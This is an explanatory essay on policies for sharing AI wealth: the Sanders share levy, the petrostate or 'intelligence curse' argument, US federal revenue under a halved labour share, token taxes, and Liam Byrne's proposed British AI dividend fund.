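Even stable majority support might not be enough to change policy. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the wishes of well-off Americans and organised interest groups, the average citizen's opinion had almost no effect.

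Other political scientists dispute the last finding. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same proposals in 2017 and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of them. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a small advantage that would still add up over many decisions.

Neither study fits the share levy well, because the "rich" Americans in both were people near the top tenth of incomes, many of whom might welcome $1,000 a year and have no special attachment to Anthropic's founders. Sanders has more reason to worry that large changes seldom pass at all. His bill would also face organised opposition from some of the world's most valuable companies, and its beneficiaries are not yet receiving anything they could organise to defend.

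### After the midterms

Sanders planned to campaign on AI ownership before the November 2026 elections, and Democratic candidates such as Bores and Mallory McMorrow, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, had their own plans for workers. The elections did not remove the main obstacles, however they changed the balance of power in Congress. A bill usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, although a budget procedure lets some tax measures pass with a simple majority. Trump remains president until January 2029 and could veto any bill that goes further than he wants.

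Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, are the only part of these plans already in law. The law gives them no claim on AI companies, and they hold AI shares only through index funds or gifts from donors. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Sanders would then have to reintroduce his.

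## Is AI wealth like oil wealth?

The American proposals of 2026 all relied on voters still having the power to make AI companies share some of their wealth. A more pessimistic argument is that voters will lose this power. Once AI does most of the work, governments and large firms could live on income that few people help to produce, as the rulers of some petrostates live on oil. They would then have little reason to spend money on everyone else.

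### The petrostate argument

Drago and Laine (2025) named the problem after the resource curse in *The Intelligence Curse*. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a broader study of economies, cultures and states. Their combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. States and firms invest in people who are useful to them or who could threaten them. People pay taxes, make goods and serve in armies, and they can also vote, strike or revolt.
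2. AI will become able to do nearly all of this work more cheaply, including the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants.
3. The income will go to the few companies that own the models, chips and power supplies, and states will live on taxes from those companies.
4. Schools, good wages and unemployment benefits will then bring states and firms no return.
5. People without wages will have little to bargain with, because nobody will miss their work and machines will guard the government.
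6. States and firms will therefore stop investing in people, unless something other than self-interest makes them continue.

This can happen without anyone wishing the public harm. Drago and Laine take schoolteachers as an example. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but that does not help if the government no longer gains from educating children and parents have no wages to pay for a school.

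They expect the AI version to be worse than the original. Even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, because oil runs out and AI does not. A ruler who relies on oil also still needs human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues add that sharing the money could make the political problem worse. A government that taxes wages needs its workers. If it taxes AI companies instead and sends everyone a cheque, it can manage without them, while the people who live on the cheque depend on the government.

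### How far AI resembles oil

| Feature | Oil in a typical petrostate | AI in the United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The state | Private shareholders |
| Whether it can move | The field stays where it is | Data centres stay, but models and profits can leave |
| How easily the state can tax it | Officials count barrels and look up the price | Companies set both the unit and the price |
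| What competition does | Cheap fields stay profitable | Rivals can match a model and undercut it |
| What came first | Often a weak or autocratic state | Two centuries of elections |

The clearest difference is who owns the wealth. Oil money goes directly to the Saudi government, but AI money goes to founders, employees and companies such as Amazon, and Washington receives only what it collects in taxes. In the United States, the risk that owners become too powerful to tax therefore comes before the risk that the government no longer needs taxpayers. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hurt democracy only after governments had taken the rent from foreign companies. A large public stake in AI would be a small step in the same direction, since the $350 billion a year that Senator Sanders's office expects from his fund is less than 7% of current federal revenue.

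An oil state also sells to foreigners, so it can prosper while its people are poor. AI companies sell mostly to firms whose customers are ordinary households, and consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy. Drago and Laine reply that companies could increasingly trade with one another and with the very rich, who might want rockets to Mars more than coffee shops. Such an economy is possible. No single firm would prevent it by paying people it did not need, because those people's spending would mostly benefit its competitors.

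Governments have less hold on AI when its wealth can be moved abroad, though the effect is smaller than one might expect. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) modelled a country that buys its AI from a foreign company. Moving the servers abroad did not change what the country collected from a tax on AI sales to its residents. The country collected less from this tax when the company moved its profits on paper by recording sales in a low-tax country. When the company could do this easily, a package of taxes raised 5.3% of national output instead of 7.6%.

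### Competition and open-weight models

Competition could remove the rent altogether. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these are good enough, American companies cannot charge much more than the cost of running their own. An oil company whose field is cheap to operate faces less of this risk, because its rivals cannot copy the field.

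In Wossnig's model, if nothing limits the rent from AI, foreigners end up owning about 69% of the country's capital, because the foreign AI company keeps reinvesting its rent there. Full competition reduces that share towards zero, but it also leaves the government with no rent to tax, because the gains go to AI users.

Cheap AI may therefore keep a country from becoming like a petrostate and still leave workers worse off. Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares a competitive AI industry with a monopoly. A monopolist charges more, so firms replace fewer workers, and the wages of people who compete with AI fall less. Competition makes the economy as a whole larger, but the people whose work AI can do lose more unless the government compensates them.

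The rent might also move to the owners of chips, robots and data centres, as Growiec and colleagues expect. That would make AI wealth more like oil, because a government can find a data centre and its owner cannot move it.

### Democracy before the windfall

Drago and Laine accept that some countries escape the resource curse. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. The United States and most other rich countries are already quite democratic as AI develops, but China, the other main home of leading AI companies, is not.

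Norway is less reassuring than it looks, because taxes on the non-oil economy still pay for most of its budget. It shows how a democracy handles a windfall, but not how one behaves when its people's work has lost its value. Alaska is a closer comparison because the state doesn't tax wages, and its voters have still kept both public schools and a dividend. But Alaska is part of a larger country whose courts and constitution would stop a governor from cancelling elections.

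### Half the wages, the same revenue

How soon a government would stop needing the country's workers depends on where its money comes from. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) puts federal revenue at $4.485 trillion for the first ten months of fiscal year 2026, or about $5.38 trillion a year at that rate. Individual income tax and social insurance contributions make up 87% of this revenue, and corporate income tax makes up only 6.5%.

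The tax that employers withhold from pay can be used to estimate how much individual income and payroll tax comes from wages. According to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), withheld tax made up 79% of the two taxes combined. This estimate is rough because some withholding comes from pensions and some workers later get a refund.

The US government borrowed $1.99 trillion in the 2026 financial year, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026) puts that at 6.2% of national income, so national income was about $32 trillion.

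Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share in the United States at about 60%, or $19.2 trillion. If AI halved that share to 30% while the economy stayed the same size, wages would fall by $9.6 trillion and capital income would rise from $12.8 trillion to $22.4 trillion. If every tax kept its present average rate, revenue would change as follows.

| Source (trillions of dollars a year) | Now | Labour share halved |
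|---|---|---|
| Tax withheld from pay | 3.68 | 1.84 |
| Other individual income tax | 0.99 | 1.74 |
| Company income tax | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Tariffs and other taxes | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | 5.38 | 4.56 |

The government loses $1.84 trillion from wages and gains $1.01 trillion from capital, because it taxes wages at an average of about 19% and capital at about 10.5%. To close the gap of $0.83 trillion, it would have to raise the average rate on capital to

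($1.35 trillion + $1.84 trillion) ÷ $22.4 trillion = 14.2%

where $1.35 trillion is what capital pays now. An increase from 10.5% to 14.2% is not dramatic. If Congress put the whole burden on company profits, however, the company tax rate would have to rise from 21% to about 49%, even if no company found a way to avoid it.

The calculation is optimistic about government revenue because it assumes that the extra capital income is as easy to tax as existing capital income. Much of it could be gains on unsold shares, like those of Anthropic's founders, which income tax does not cover. If the extra income went untaxed, the government would lose the full $1.84 trillion, about a third of its revenue. The AI boom has not increased company tax receipts so far. CBO reports that they fell by 23% between October and April from the year before, to $197 billion.

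Replacing the government's revenue is also much easier than replacing people's wages. Workers in the example lose $7.8 trillion after tax. To replace that as well as its own lost revenue, the government would need to take almost half of all income from capital. But if AI doubled the size of the economy, a labour share of 30% would give workers the same total wages as today.

Drago and Laine suggest watching company taxes for signs that the curse is taking hold. They note that these taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. With a company tax rate of 49%, the US share would be about 27%, close to Norway's oil share. But a third of federal revenue would still come from taxes on pay. A government in that position could not safely neglect its workers, so the petrostate argument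 needs a much larger fall in the labour share than the one considered here.

### Weak states and elections

Drago and Laine blame oil for a pattern that may have other causes. Many oil states were poor, autocratic or at war before they produced oil, and researchers disagree about whether oil made these problems worse. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Drago and Laine use as an example, a long history of conflict could explain people's poverty even if minerals played no part.

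They also quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that counts against a simple resource curse. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats each ruler faced, an explanation that also fits the Saudi spending packages of 2011.

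Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes. They expect AI to end that fear permanently, because it could detect plots early and armed drones could defeat an uprising. Their argument is a good reason to worry about dictatorships. In the model of voting rights that Acemoglu and Robinson applied to Britain, the rich extended the vote because the poor could have revolted. A government safe from revolt would not have that reason to share power.

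People who already have the vote are in a stronger position, as pensioners show. Most of them no longer work, so they cannot strike, and governments do not need them as soldiers. Yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans, made up 37% of federal spending in the first ten months of the 2026 financial year. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians who cut their benefits tend to lose votes.

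Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections could continue but expect them to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is, so electing different politicians might change little. A government that needed its citizens less would also lose less by restricting their rights.

The example of pensioners does not fully answer this. Working people pay for pensions through their taxes, and they support them partly because they expect to retire. If almost everyone depended on income from a few AI companies, no large group of taxpayers would have the same interest in keeping the system going. Still, somebody would have to take the vote away or make it meaningless, and people would have time to resist. Votes probably give the public years to secure a claim on AI income, but relying on them for longer would be risky.

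Others doubt that AI will replace so many people. Growiec and colleagues find that if some essential tasks still require humans, workers move into those tasks, become scarce and earn good wages. In Wossnig's model, the labour share settles at about 60% if new kinds of work appear as fast as AI removes old ones, and at about 40% if none appear. Even the lower figure is above the 30% in the revenue example. The petrostate argument depends on how much new work there will be, which neither model predicts.

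### Which taxes would last

Growiec and colleagues compare about a dozen policies under the assumption that AI eventually does all essential work. They conclude that only policies that target the ownership of capital, or the income from it, would keep inequality down permanently. One is "universal basic capital", in which everyone owns an equal stake in the economy's machines. People must not be able to sell these stakes, or ownership would concentrate again, as Meidner's team had feared in Sweden.

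The alternative is to tax capital and pay everyone an equal income. The payment would have to grow with capital income. If the economy grew by 10% a year, a fixed payment worth 1% of average income at the start would be worth less than 0.4% after ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby to keep the payment growing slowly, which is a reason to prefer giving people the capital itself.

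Another proposal is for governments to cap the number of AI chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits. But the cap would need many countries to agree, and it would slow growth if governments set it too low.

In Wossnig's simulation of 2,000 households, taxing what people own reduces wealth inequality more than taxing what they earn. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.63. An income tax that funds a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a yearly 2% wealth tax lowers it to 0.15. Most of the reduction from the wealth tax comes from the first percentage point, and the later the tax starts, the more inequality remains at the end of the simulation.

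The gap between 0.58 and 0.15 overstates the case for a wealth tax. The coefficient measures wealth, so a basic income could greatly improve people's living standards without changing it much. The state also collects part of the wealth tax in shares, at a fixed value and with no fall in their price. In practice, investors would probably pay less for shares if the state took some of them every year. Wossnig treats the size of the effect as an upper limit.

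The two studies disagree about whether the owners of AI models or the owners of chips will earn most of the profits. Wossnig assumes that the owner of the best model can always charge more than the model costs to run, and that competition drives the return on chips towards zero. Growiec and colleagues assume nearly the reverse. A government that taxed only AI software or only data centres would be relying on one of these assumptions, while a fund that owned shares in both kinds of company would not have to.

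A fund that waits for AI profits may also have little to pay out when the first workers lose their jobs. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's early profits are too small to compensate the workers it displaces, even if the government takes all the profits. Until profits grow large enough, the money has to come partly from people whose pay rises because they build AI, such as engineers.

The tax rate on highly paid workers would then depend on the government's goal. If it only wants to keep displaced workers as well off as before, the rate rises at first and later falls, because a richer economy can meet a fixed target more easily. If it wants them to keep their share of national income, the rate has to go on rising.

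### Token taxes

AI companies usually charge customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding a percentage tax to that bill. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to a $1 purchase. The government of the country where the customer lives would collect the tax.

They want governments to pass the tax early, before AI income makes governments less interested in their citizens' needs. It could apply only to companies above a certain size and take effect only once AI was clearly transforming the economy. Like other advance commitments, it would cost companies little to accept now and be harder for them to fight later, as long as lawmakers did not repeal it in the meantime.

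Charging a percentage avoids a problem with the rival idea of a fixed charge per token, which the writer Dave Friedman raised and Wossnig describes. Token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 charge is a 10% tax. After one such fall, the tokens cost 5 cents and the same charge is a 2,000% tax.

Companies could still cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers, which own the computers that run the models, check the numbers against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would tax the company on an average amount of use, much as Norway sets an official oil price for companies' tax returns. Inspectors would look inside the model only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods need more research, and that a company running an open-weight model on its own computers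 could escape the tax entirely.

A larger problem is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt purchases by businesses, on the grounds that taxing them would discourage investment. They want the tax system to stop favouring the replacement of employees with AI, but businesses are the ones that make that choice, and their purchases would go untaxed.

A token tax would also raise little at present. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 10% tax on all its sales worldwide, including those to businesses, would raise about $7 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the $0.83 trillion gap in the revenue example. Sales would grow, but Growiec and colleagues rank this tax as the least effective of all in the long run, because they expect software's share of income to shrink towards zero. Token taxes therefore make more sense during the transition than as a permanent source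 of revenue.

### Countries without a leading AI company

Most countries buy their AI from abroad and cannot tax the owners. Wossnig, using Britain as an example, assumes that AI companies take a quarter of the value created in knowledge work as rent. About 13% of British output would then leave the country every year as licence fees. The richest people in this example live in San Francisco, so inequality within Britain looks lower than it would if they lived there.

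| Tax | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign-owned share of British capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI sales in Britain | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Ordinary company tax raises almost nothing here, because the British branch deducts the licence fee before it calculates its profit. The taxes on sales and licence fees raise much more, but output falls by about a fifth when Wossnig lets AI companies respond by offering less in Britain. The ownership figures depend on the foreign owner reinvesting its income in Britain. If it took the money home instead, it would own none of the country's capital, but Britain would be poorer.

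Governments cannot freely set these rates. Tax treaties commonly cap taxes on fees sent abroad at about 15%, half the rate Wossnig assumes. Britain has taxed the revenue of large digital companies at 2% since 2020, and the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that keep such taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since the United States would find it harder to punish the whole European Union than one member. At today's prices, a country acting alone would risk tariffs for very little revenue. If Anthropic made 5% of its sales in Britain, a 2% levy on them would raise about $68 million a year, or $1 a person.

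Even at the right rate, a tax on AI use would raise little in poorer countries, because people there use less AI. Their citizens cannot vote on American taxes, and American companies do not depend on them as workers. Poorer countries would have to rely on voluntary arrangements such as the Windfall Clause, which no AI company appears to have signed.

Some governments want their own data centres instead. Nvidia markets these as "AI factories" that give a country control over its AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares this business with oil-producing countries' struggle to control their fields, and warns that the companies selling such sovereignty also gain technological control over the buyer. A government could keep pumping oil from a field it had nationalised, but if it seized a data centre, it would have to replace the chips within about five years and would need the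 same foreign suppliers to do so.

### Liam Byrne's British fund

Britain has public money, infrastructure and data that AI companies need. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains whenever these help to create private wealth. Byrne, a Labour member of parliament, would build it out of the existing UK Sovereign AI Fund.

He points to electricity as the main shortage. Britain has at least 500 data centres, another 315 projects have applied to connect to the grid, and firms like Microsoft are being offered connection dates as late as 2033. Suppose a data centre would earn £1 billion a year and the government could connect it three years early. The owner would gain about £3 billion, so it could give the government shares worth £1 billion and still be far better off. Because of the commitment problem, the government would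 have to take the shares before connecting the data centre.

Byrne's argument is about public consent as much as money. He fears that people who expect to gain nothing from AI will resist data centres and the use of AI at work, which would leave Britain poorer. In a poll King's College London published in May, 65% of the British public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. Only a quarter of British businesses were using AI in late 2025.

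The fund would have its strongest claim on land, power and buildings, and little claim on the models. If Wossnig is right that the lasting rent belongs to whoever owns the best model, most of the money would still go to California and the fund would earn an ordinary return on property. If Growiec and colleagues are right that chips and data centres will take most of the income, Britain would own part of the assets that earn it.
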